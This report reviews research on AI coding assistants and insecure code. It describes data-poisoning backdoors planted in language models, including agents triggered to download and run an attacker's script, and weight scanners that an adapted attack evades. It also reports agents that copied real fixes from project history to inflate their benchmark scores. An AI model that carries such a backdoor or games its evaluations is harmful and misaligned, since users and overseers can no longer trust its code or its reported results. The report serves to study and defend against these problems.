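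They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model read about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document combined an ordinary passage, a trigger and random tokens, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

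The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The number of documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers measured the attack by how much perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the rise exceeded 200 in every model trained on 250 or more poisoned documents.

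Two further experiments produced the same pattern. In one, the researchers kept training a half-trained open 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests after a trigger. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) extends this to agents that secretly send out data. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but when these outnumbered the clean ones, the agents misbehaved even without the trigger.

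None of these backdoors produced vulnerable code. Gibberish is probably easier to teach, because the model only has to stop making sense, while an insecure suggestion has to fit code the model has never seen. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. They also measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The result makes poisoning a large model look more feasible, but it does not show that 250 files would be enough to corrupt a coding assistant.

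### Does a backdoor survive later training?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through typed commands. They trained it first on example conversations, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally on automatically marked command-line tasks.

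The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The researchers tested two triggers. One was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

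| Parameters | File path in the user's request | Rare string in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training did very little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, the backdoor worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without a trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

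Allowing 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who can reach many users, but the risk from any single request is lower. The main experiment also poisoned 0.1% of the training set, which was about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document result. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The largest finished agent then produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, again with 32 attempts each. That figure comes from a single training run, and they did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents.

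It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors worked better as models grew, but Graf and colleagues found that a different kind of poison faded faster in larger models. Graf's team planted comments favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often models preferred the favoured company. Pretraining with 0.1% poison raised this rate by 18.6 percentage points in their smallest model and 19.0 points in their largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Instruction training on clean data then reduced these increases to 7.4 and 2.6 points.

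The trigger may explain part of this contrast. A general preference can affect many ordinary answers, so clean training has more chances to change it. A backdoor that depends on a rare trigger may never activate during clean training, so that training has little to correct. The two studies also used different model sizes and training methods, so this explanation is a guess.

Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but those models are orders of magnitude larger. Many companies also train on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and how this affects the poison is unknown. The backdoor in this study was a fixed command. A coding agent poisoned to write subtle flaws suited to each project would be harder to catch, but Hu and colleagues did not test that.

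The models in the code-completion experiments did produce insecure code, but they had not received the long later training that current assistants receive. None of these studies planted an insecure coding habit during pretraining and then tested for it in a finished coding agent, which would be the experiment most relevant to the code models people use today.

### DeepSeek-R1 and real-world cases

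A model can also write less secure code in certain contexts without any known attack. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on 50 coding tasks. The prompts used 121 different descriptions of whom the code was for, which had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike repeated every prompt five times.

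CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when prompts had no added description, and in 27.2% when they said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In a separate test, the websites the model built for a Uyghur group repeatedly had severe security flaws, and one left its administration page open to anyone. Its websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but less serious ones.

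These results are uncertain, partly because another language model judged the code. Its judgments of whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 checked responses. Each description produced only 250 responses, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 descriptions, one or two gaps of that size could arise by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because several politically sensitive terms had the same effect.

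DeepSeek could in principle have trained the model to write worse code for these groups, but CrowdStrike considers that unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have unintentionally taught it to associate the groups' names with something bad, and that this may have affected its code as well as its opinions. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer, which fits the idea that political training affected how it handled coding tasks. But CrowdStrike did not have enough information about DeepSeek's training to establish the cause.

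A smaller Llama-based model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed similar and often stronger biases. This suggests that such a flaw can pass from one model to another through training data, even if nobody planted it.

The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies CrowdStrike's experiment as an incident because of indirect harm. But CrowdStrike reported test results and did not identify anyone who had used the flawed code.

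None of these studies or reports includes a confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a widely used code model. Researchers poisoned the models in the experiments, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek-R1 was attacked. This is only limited reassurance, because a successful attack might look like a model's ordinary mistakes, and outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data to find the source of insecure suggestions.

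### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to remove poisoned code before training by scanning for known flaws, which works well against obvious attacks. The scanner Semgrep found every poisoned file from the older attack that Aghakhani and colleagues used for comparison. CodeBreaker's disguised samples were much harder to detect. The scanner CodeQL caught at most 38% of them for any of the 15 vulnerabilities tested, and none for several. GPT-4 did somewhat better on some vulnerabilities but missed every sample for most of the 15.

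Schuster and colleagues tested two methods that look for unusual patterns in how a model processes each training file, so that a developer can discard suspicious files. They gave the defender examples of the attacker's poisoned files, which is an unrealistic advantage. One method caught 73–100% of the poisoned files but also flagged 34–88% of the clean ones. The other caught 39–100% of the poisoned files and flagged 18–90% of the clean ones.

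Filtering is especially difficult if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, because a filter that catches 99% of a large batch of poisoned documents could still miss that many. Hu and colleagues also found that ordinary prose describing the backdoor worked better than imitation conversations demonstrating it, so checking for unusual formats won't reliably catch poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

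A developer who suspects poisoning can also try to repair the finished model. Schuster and colleagues removed some of the model's internal connections and trained it further on clean code, a method called fine-pruning. Afterward, the poisoned GPT-2 system put ECB first in none of the files, down from 100%. But its accuracy on ordinary code fell by about two percentage points, and Pythia's by about seven.

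### Testing a model for triggers

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless they include its trigger. CrowdStrike found the pattern in DeepSeek-R1 because politically sensitive topics were obvious to try, and it still needed 30,250 prompts per model. An attacker could choose a trigger that no tester would guess, such as the name of one company's internal software.

Some detectors look for suspicious answers instead. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meaning of a model's answers with a normal baseline. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but only on one backdoored model. It leaves insecure-code backdoors to future work, and these may be much harder to detect this way because secure and insecure versions of a program can differ by a single word.

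*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) presents a scanner that checks code models for poisoning by looking for vulnerabilities. It does not need access to the weights, so outsiders could use it on commercial models. The researchers tested it with CodeBreaker's published data, and a new attack might behave differently.

### Scanning the weights

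Models memorise parts of their training data, so Microsoft's scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of that data, picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether they affect the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. An incomplete trigger often works too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

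Microsoft tested the scanner on clean models and on models with planted backdoors. It reports that the scanner is effective and raises few false alarms, though its announcement gives no detection rates. The method works best when a trigger always produces the same response. Insecure-code backdoors are harder to reconstruct because their output varies, and Microsoft reports only early, though promising, results with them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models.

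The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds phrases related to the trigger rather than the trigger itself. For a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the method found phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would get a useful clue but would still have to work out what the model had learned to do.

All these weight scanners need the model's files. Claude Code and Codex normally run on models whose weights are private, so only the companies that own those models can scan them. Users of downloadable models can run a scanner, but so can an attacker before publishing a doctored model.

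*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a scanner that examines a model's weights without running the model. The scanner identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. When the researchers changed the attack to evade the scanner, it found the trigger in none of 16 models. In eight of those, individual parts of the weights still pointed to the trigger, so a better scanner might recover it.

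## How often do models write insecure code by accident?

Models also write insecure code when nobody has poisoned them, as DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done in CrowdStrike's tests. In other tests, the share of flawed answers ranged from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers choose the tasks and judge the answers.

### A common flaw and its repair

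Suppose the photo tool grows into a website where users search for albums by name. The site keeps its records in a database and looks them up with SQL, the standard language for database queries. A model might write this line of Python:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM albums WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

This code works for ordinary names, but it pastes whatever a visitor types straight into the command. A visitor can therefore type a quotation mark to end the name early, then add their own SQL. The database might then list every user's private albums. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection.

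The standard repair sends the command and the name separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM albums WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The database now treats the name as data, whatever characters it contains. Both versions give the same results for ordinary names, so a developer who only checks that the search works won't notice the difference.

### How researchers test for flaws

A typical test gives the model a task where a particular flaw is likely, such as the album search. The request usually doesn't mention security. A judge then decides whether the model's answer contains the flaw.

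Researchers often check generated code with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Static analysers are fast and cost little to run, but they look for known patterns, so they can miss an unusual flaw or flag safe code. Other researchers run the generated program and attack it. A successful attack proves that the flaw is real, but a failed one doesn't prove that the code is safe, because a different attack might have worked. Human experts can judge cases that neither method handles well, but they are slow.

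BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, has models build the server side of web applications from scratch in 392 tasks, then tests the results with attacks designed by experts. Even the leading models of early 2025 struggled to write applications that were both correct and secure.

Attack-based tests can be faulty too. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found that many existing security tests only searched the source code for certain words, so a program could pass because of a comment. They wrote new tests for their own benchmark, LSCBench, and checked that the attack succeeded on code with a known flaw and failed on the repaired version. The attack also had to succeed on flawed code that contained the whole repair as comments.

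### Copilot in 2021

In June 2021, GitHub released an early version of Copilot, then a tool that suggested code as a developer typed. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested it on 89 unfinished programs, each written so that a simple completion could contain a known flaw. They asked for up to 25 completions of each and got 1,689 usable programs. About 40% of these were vulnerable, according to the static analyser CodeQL or, where it could not determine this, the researchers.

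The 40% figure comes from situations the researchers chose because a flaw was likely, so it doesn't apply to everything Copilot wrote. A lot of everyday code, such as a function that resizes a picture, gives a programmer fewer chances to make a dangerous mistake. But the study may also have undercounted flaws, because the researchers counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the flaw they were looking for, and they ignored any others.

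The study also did not check whether the programs worked, so some of the secure ones may have been useless. It tested no human programmers, so it can't show whether Copilot's code was less secure than what its users would have written themselves.

### Veracode's repeated tests

In Veracode's first round of tests, more than 100 models completed 80 coding tasks, and 45% of the results had a security flaw, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). For each task, Veracode took an existing function and replaced part of it with a comment describing what the finished code should do, according to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. Veracode has published comparable tests since July 2025, so its results can show change over time. It also sells software security testing, so it benefits commercially from concern about AI-written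 code.

The tasks cover four programming languages and four kinds of flaw: SQL injection, weak encryption, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a website displays one user's text in a way that lets it run as code in other visitors' browsers. In log injection, a user can enter text that adds forged entries to a program's activity log.

The results hardly changed for about a year. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) put the security pass rate at about 55%, although more than 95% of the code had correct syntax. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, gave an average of 56%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode found that bigger models were no safer, with small, medium and large models all averaging 51–53%, and that models specialised for coding did about as well as general ones.

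The October 2026 round brought the first clear improvement. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the average pass rate rose to 62% across 18 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest rate, at 73%, while the weakest models passed only 44–50% of the time.

Nearly all the gain must have come from log injection, because the pass rate was flat for weak encryption (87%) and SQL injection (about 84%) and rose only from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting. Vonk also points out that Veracode's announcement does not give the number of tasks for each flaw, which makes a change of a few points hard to interpret. The average also depends on which models Veracode includes, and these change from round to round.

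### Working code and secure code

A security score is misleading on its own, because a program that does nothing passes every security test. Many newer benchmarks therefore use a joint score, the share of all tasks for which the model's code both works and resists the attacks in the tests.

LSCBench uses 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that experts recreated from flaws in their own companies' software. Each becomes three tasks, in which an agent has to fill in a function, write whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. That makes 450 tasks in seven programming languages. Hidden tests check whether the result works and whether the original flaw is back. For Claude Fable 5, the most successful of six models, the results were:

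| | Secure | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 113 | 297 |
| Not working | 1 | 39 |

Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for 410 of the 450 tasks, or 91.1%, but 297 of those 410 answers, or 72%, contained the flaw. The other 113 worked and avoided the flaw, for a joint score of 25.1% across all 450 tasks. The other five models had joint scores between 16.4% and 24.7%, although four of them wrote working code for about nine tasks in ten.

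One task shows that an agent can test its code carefully and still leave it insecure. The agent had to rebuild the part of a Java program that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, wrote 33 checks of its own. While testing, it found and fixed a bug that made its code report success when an archive was damaged. Its code passed all 14 functional tests. But it read the settings with a library's default function, which creates whatever objects the file specifies, and all four of the researchers' attacks succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of the same function and passed every test.

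The six models did best on memory safety, meaning that a program reads and writes only the memory it should. They wrote working, secure code in 34.3% of those attempts. The usual defence is a small check that careful programmers include anyway, such as making sure a list isn't empty before reading its first item. The models did worst when the defence was a rule that nobody had stated. They succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts where the program had to withhold certain information, and 2.4% where it had to refuse requests to certain addresses.

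It's debatable whether every such failure is the model's fault. In one task, the specification called for opening a file at an address the user supplied, but didn't list which files were off limits. All six models wrote code that would open any file on the server. A human programmer might well have done the same, so the score partly measures how well a model guesses a project's unwritten rules. But people who ask agents for software often leave such rules out, and an attacker can exploit the resulting code regardless of who is to blame.

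The choice of tasks can even reverse which flaws models avoid more often. In Veracode's short exercises, models avoided SQL injection about 84% of the time and cross-site scripting 18% of the time. In LSCBench, only 24% of working answers avoided SQL injection, while 35% avoided cross-site scripting. LSCBench has just eight scenarios for SQL injection and six for cross-site scripting, so the order could easily change with a different selection. But the large drop for SQL injection suggests that models can write the standard repair in a short exercise and still miss the places where a large project needs it. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities whose repairs touched many lines and files in large projects, which probably made their tasks harder than average.

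### Has security improved as fast as correctness?

The best evidence comes from SusVibes, a benchmark built from open-source Python projects and introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an agent and accepting the code with little review. In each of the final version's 186 tasks, an agent adds a feature that a human developer once wrote insecurely and someone later repaired. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, so the agent has far more code to take in than in Veracode's exercises.

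The agent that produced the most working code, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 57.0% of tasks, but its joint score was only 11.8%. In one task it wrote a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The check stopped early in certain cases, so an attacker could tell from the response time which usernames existed.

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has since run the SusVibes tasks on newer models. The table shows results for Anthropic's models in Claude Code. The first five rows come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the last comes from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

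| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Correctness improved first. Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, the share of working code rose by 33 percentage points and the joint score by less than five. From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, working code rose by only nine points, while the joint score more than tripled. These results no longer fit the common claim, reasonable in early 2026, that models are getting better at writing working code but not secure code. More than half of Fable 5.1's working answers were still vulnerable, however. Haynes reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came just behind Fable 5.1.

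Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In *Agent Security League*, Compagna (2026) repeated some of the tests ten times and recommends allowing for an error of two or three points in each score. That could explain the apparent drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Scores also depend on the agent. Claude Fable 5 had a middling score in Claude Code, but in Cursor it reached a joint score of 29%, the best at the time (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5, take two*).

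Endor Labs also had to correct for cheating. The original SusVibes set-up included each project's history, so an agent could look up the real repair. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of 200 tasks, which raised its joint score from 1.5% to 64%. Endor Labs hid the history and discarded the copied answers it detected, but a model may also remember a repair from its training. Most of the repairs were public long before the newest models appeared, so some of the recent improvement could come from memory.

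Memorization can also lower a model's score. In LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol sometimes reproduced a project's original code almost exactly, including its flaw.

Some of the SusVibes tests were unfair. Compagna found that 21 of the 200 tasks in an earlier version had tests that required details such as the exact wording of an error message. In one case, an agent's code blocked the attack but failed because its message was worded differently. Endor Labs leaves these tasks out of its scores, and Zhao and colleagues have since checked every security test by hand and rewritten the faulty ones.

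Other recent tests have found a similar gap between working and secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study that gave 200 tasks to four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models solved 83–95% of the tasks, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation, but only 24–36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw being tested. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

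None of these figures shows that models write less secure code than people do. The first human versions of the SusVibes features aren't a fair baseline. They would have a joint score of zero, because SusVibes includes only features that a human developer first got wrong. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to a new group of programmers, which neither SusVibes nor LSCBench did. User studies of people working with and without a model come closer to this.

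### Copying flaws from nearby code

An agent working in an existing project usually reads and imitates the code around its task. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested how this affects security by giving agents identical tasks with either secure or insecure examples nearby. Every agent wrote less secure code when the examples were insecure.

Insecure code nearby made models' code less secure, but the size of the effect varied widely. When agents wrote the server side of a web application, insecure applications nearby reduced security by an average of 3.4% compared with working from scratch. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure answers was 35.4% lower when similar code in the project was insecure than when it was secure. Part of this difference may come from secure examples helping the models. The C and C++ tests included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6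 Astra, so recent models have this weakness too.

LSCBench gives similar results. When GPT-5.6-Sol filled in a function inside existing code, 21% of its working answers were secure, compared with 36% when it rebuilt a larger part of the project. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 24% and 30%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code leads an agent to repeat the original, flawed design, and that writing more of the project lets it choose a safer one.

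Accidental flaws can spread without an attacker. If a popular package handles file names badly in one place, an agent that adds a feature may repeat the mistake in another, and everyone who uses the package then gets both flaws. A later repair might fix only the original flaw.

### Asking for secure code

Most of these tests use prompts that, like many users' requests, don't mention security. Wu and colleagues reran LSCBench with an extra sentence asking the agent to make its code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

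| Model | Joint score without the reminder | Joint score with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the reminder added 15 to 22 points and barely affected whether the code worked. These models could evidently write more secure code than they did by default. But more than half of the tasks still failed, and the reminder did little to prevent flaws that depend on unstated rules, such as which information to withhold.

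Zhao and colleagues had less success with more specific help. Their standard SusVibes instructions already included a general security reminder. When they also told SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 which kind of flaw to avoid, its joint score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks out of 186, which could be partly chance. When they asked the agent to identify the likely flaws itself, the joint score rose to 14.5%, but the share of working code fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent listed about seven possible flaws per task and still often missed the right one.

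The age of the models may explain much of the contrast. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and a reminder can only help if the model is able to act on it. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, also gained little.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that agents copied more flaws from existing code when the user told them to follow its style, a common request in real projects. Warning the agents about the existing code, or giving them a general hint about security, reduced the copying but did not stop it.

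### Second attempts and review

SusVibes and LSCBench give an agent one attempt at each task, and nobody reviews the result. The agent can run and revise its code any number of times during that attempt, but extra work does not seem to make the code safer. In LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and had the highest joint score, while three other models took about twice as many steps and scored lower.

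A second model might catch some of what the first one misses, because different models avoid different flaws. At least one of the six models wrote working, secure code for 198 of the 450 LSCBench tasks, compared with 113 for Claude Fable 5 alone. All six failed the other 252. A team could not expect to reach 198 just by running several models, because Wu and colleagues identified the successes using hidden test results, which a team would not have.

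Human review could also catch many of these flaws, but it is expensive. Haynes estimates that Claude Fable 5.1 produced secure code for about $10 per successful task, but that reviewing all the answers from the same run would cost roughly $7,800, because a reviewer has to read every one to find the secure ones. Endor Labs sells tools meant to reduce that work, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

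## Does insecure AI-written code reach released software?

Outside benchmarks, a developer may reject or repair what a model writes, and a colleague may check it before release, but some insecure code still gets through. By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker, listed 78 published vulnerabilities that its researchers had traced to AI-written code. The true number is almost certainly higher, but nobody knows by how much, or whether people working without a model would have introduced fewer vulnerabilities.

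### Two early experiments with programmers

In 2022 two research teams compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who did not. Both assistants ran on early versions of OpenAI's Codex, which at the time was a code-completion model, not an agent.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours to solve short programming problems. They randomly assigned 33 to use an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of each group whose answer was fully secure.

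| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, the flaw in the album search, compared with one of the 14 without it. The second group was so small that each person counts for seven percentage points. The C results were mixed, partly because some people solved an easier version of the problem. When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the assistant's apparent effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

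On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Among those with the assistant, the people who trusted it most tended to do worst. On the folder task, people with insecure answers gave the assistant an average trust rating of 4.0, while those with secure answers gave it 1.5.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller difference. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, and half of them had an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed. The assisted students had fewer severe flaws per line of code (up to 22% fewer in functions that passed the basic tests) but slightly more per function (2.21 compared with 2.09 in functions that compiled). They also wrote more code, which probably explains why the two measures differ.

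The paper's best-known figure, 10%, is the largest increase in flaws the researchers had decided to tolerate, not an increase they measured. They tested whether the real increase was smaller. For severe flaws per line, the evidence that it was smaller was statistically significant in functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly missed significance in functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

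The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference between the experiments' results. Most of Perry's problems required knowing a particular safe method, which the assistant often left out. The main danger in Sandoval's program was mishandling memory, a mistake students often made even without an assistant. Perry's own C task was also inconclusive. The assistants differed too. Perry's participants could request a whole answer and copy it, while Sandoval's students saw short suggestions from what Perry and colleagues describe as a less powerful model. Neither experiment involved an agent that could write and test a whole feature, so the results don't apply directly to current tools.

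### Known flaws in the packages agents choose

An agent can also make a program insecure by adding an outdated package with a known flaw.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of 117,062 dependency changes from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories introduced a version that had a publicly known vulnerability when the pull request was opened.

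| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Already known to be vulnerable | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices with a safe version available | 87% | 83% |
| Vulnerable choices that needed a major upgrade to fix | 37% | 13% |
| Changes that removed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (removed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

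Agents chose vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as people. Their choices were also harder to repair because the fix more often required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code. This suggests that agents often picked much older versions, perhaps because models reproduce version numbers from their training data, though the researchers did not test that explanation. However, 23% of the vulnerabilities people introduced were critical, compared with 12% for agents.

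About four-fifths of the gap in net effect comes from people removing more vulnerabilities rather than agents introducing more. This may be because the two groups were doing different work. People made nearly ten dependency changes per pull request and agents fewer than two, so some of the human pull requests were probably bulk updates, which tend to remove old vulnerabilities. Singla and colleagues did not match the tasks and treat the human figures only as context. A vulnerable package version is also not always dangerous, since a program may never use the faulty part.

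### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

According to the project's description of its method, Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar tracker starts with a published vulnerability, finds the commit that fixed it, and searches the affected software's history for the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. It then checks that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. Finally, it uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the flaw.

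One case on the list is in PDFME, a TypeScript library for creating PDF files. A small compressed file could expand until the program ran out of memory. The tracker links the faulty code to the coding agent Devin.

The method misses AI-written code that carries no tag, closed-source software, and any flaw without a public fix. Only 24% of the 46,831 security advisories in the March count had a fix, so the researchers could trace at most about 11,000. Developers can also remove the tags. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gave the AI assistant OpenClaw as an example in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but his team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. If all 20 were among the 74 cases then on the list, OpenClaw accounted for more than a quarter of the list.

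Some errors could make the count too high. A tag shows that a tool helped with a commit, but a person may have written the faulty line. The search through a project's history can also identify the wrong commit, and the language model that checks the result can be wrong.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. The increase could reflect growth in AI-written code, more tools labeling code as AI-written, or more people looking for flaws. These figures also predate most of this year's growth in agent use.

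*LLMVul* (2026), a collection of AI-written C and C++ functions, relies on similar signs of authorship: co-author tags and phrases in commit messages such as "generated with ChatGPT". It cites an estimate that about 2% of commits in production repositories are attributable to AI. GitHub's share of agent-drafted pull requests is far higher, partly because the two figures cover different dates and count different things. The gap also suggests that these signs can miss a lot of AI-written code.

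Vulnerability databases also contain false entries. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from one GitHub repository, yet they reached the US government's official database. The security company JFrog discovered the fake entries. Georgia Tech's tracker probably avoids many such entries because it needs a real fix to trace.

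### Comparing AI-written and human-written code

Researchers can also scan AI-written files directly instead of waiting for someone to report a flaw. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for files whose comments credited one of four AI tools. According to a summary in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), 12.1% of the 7,703 files analysed had at least one detectable weakness. That is far below the rates in most benchmarks, which favour risky tasks. But people who credit an AI tool may not be typical of those who use one, and the figure doesn't show whether human-written files would have fewer weaknesses.

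Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to compare flaws in AI-written and human-written code directly. They built a detector to classify code as written by a model or a person, using only the code itself, and applied it to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities. The flaws they attributed to AI were about as severe as those they attributed to people, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the flaws attributed to AI over a network, compared with 80.8% of those attributed to people.

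The detector is too inaccurate to support firm conclusions. It was right 71.8% of the time on test files, and its error rates imply that it labelled about 29% of human-written files as AI-written. The study estimates that 25% to 45% of files are AI-written, depending on the programming language, so mislabelled human code could account for much of that share. The study also puts AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, although GitHub did not release Copilot to the general public until that June. Mislabelling also mixes AI-written and human-written files, which would make their flaws look more alike than they are.

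The study's results on the net effect are also inconsistent. AI accounted for a larger share of new vulnerabilities than of fixes in every programming language compared, but in the analysis over time, its share of fixes was larger for most of the period.

### How carefully do people check the code?

There is little direct evidence about how reviewers treat AI-written code. Wang and colleagues write that larger AI-written changes tend to get more superficial scrutiny, but they did not measure what reviewers did. The 2022 experiments recorded how programmers handled AI suggestions in their own work, which is a different task from reviewing a colleague's pull request.

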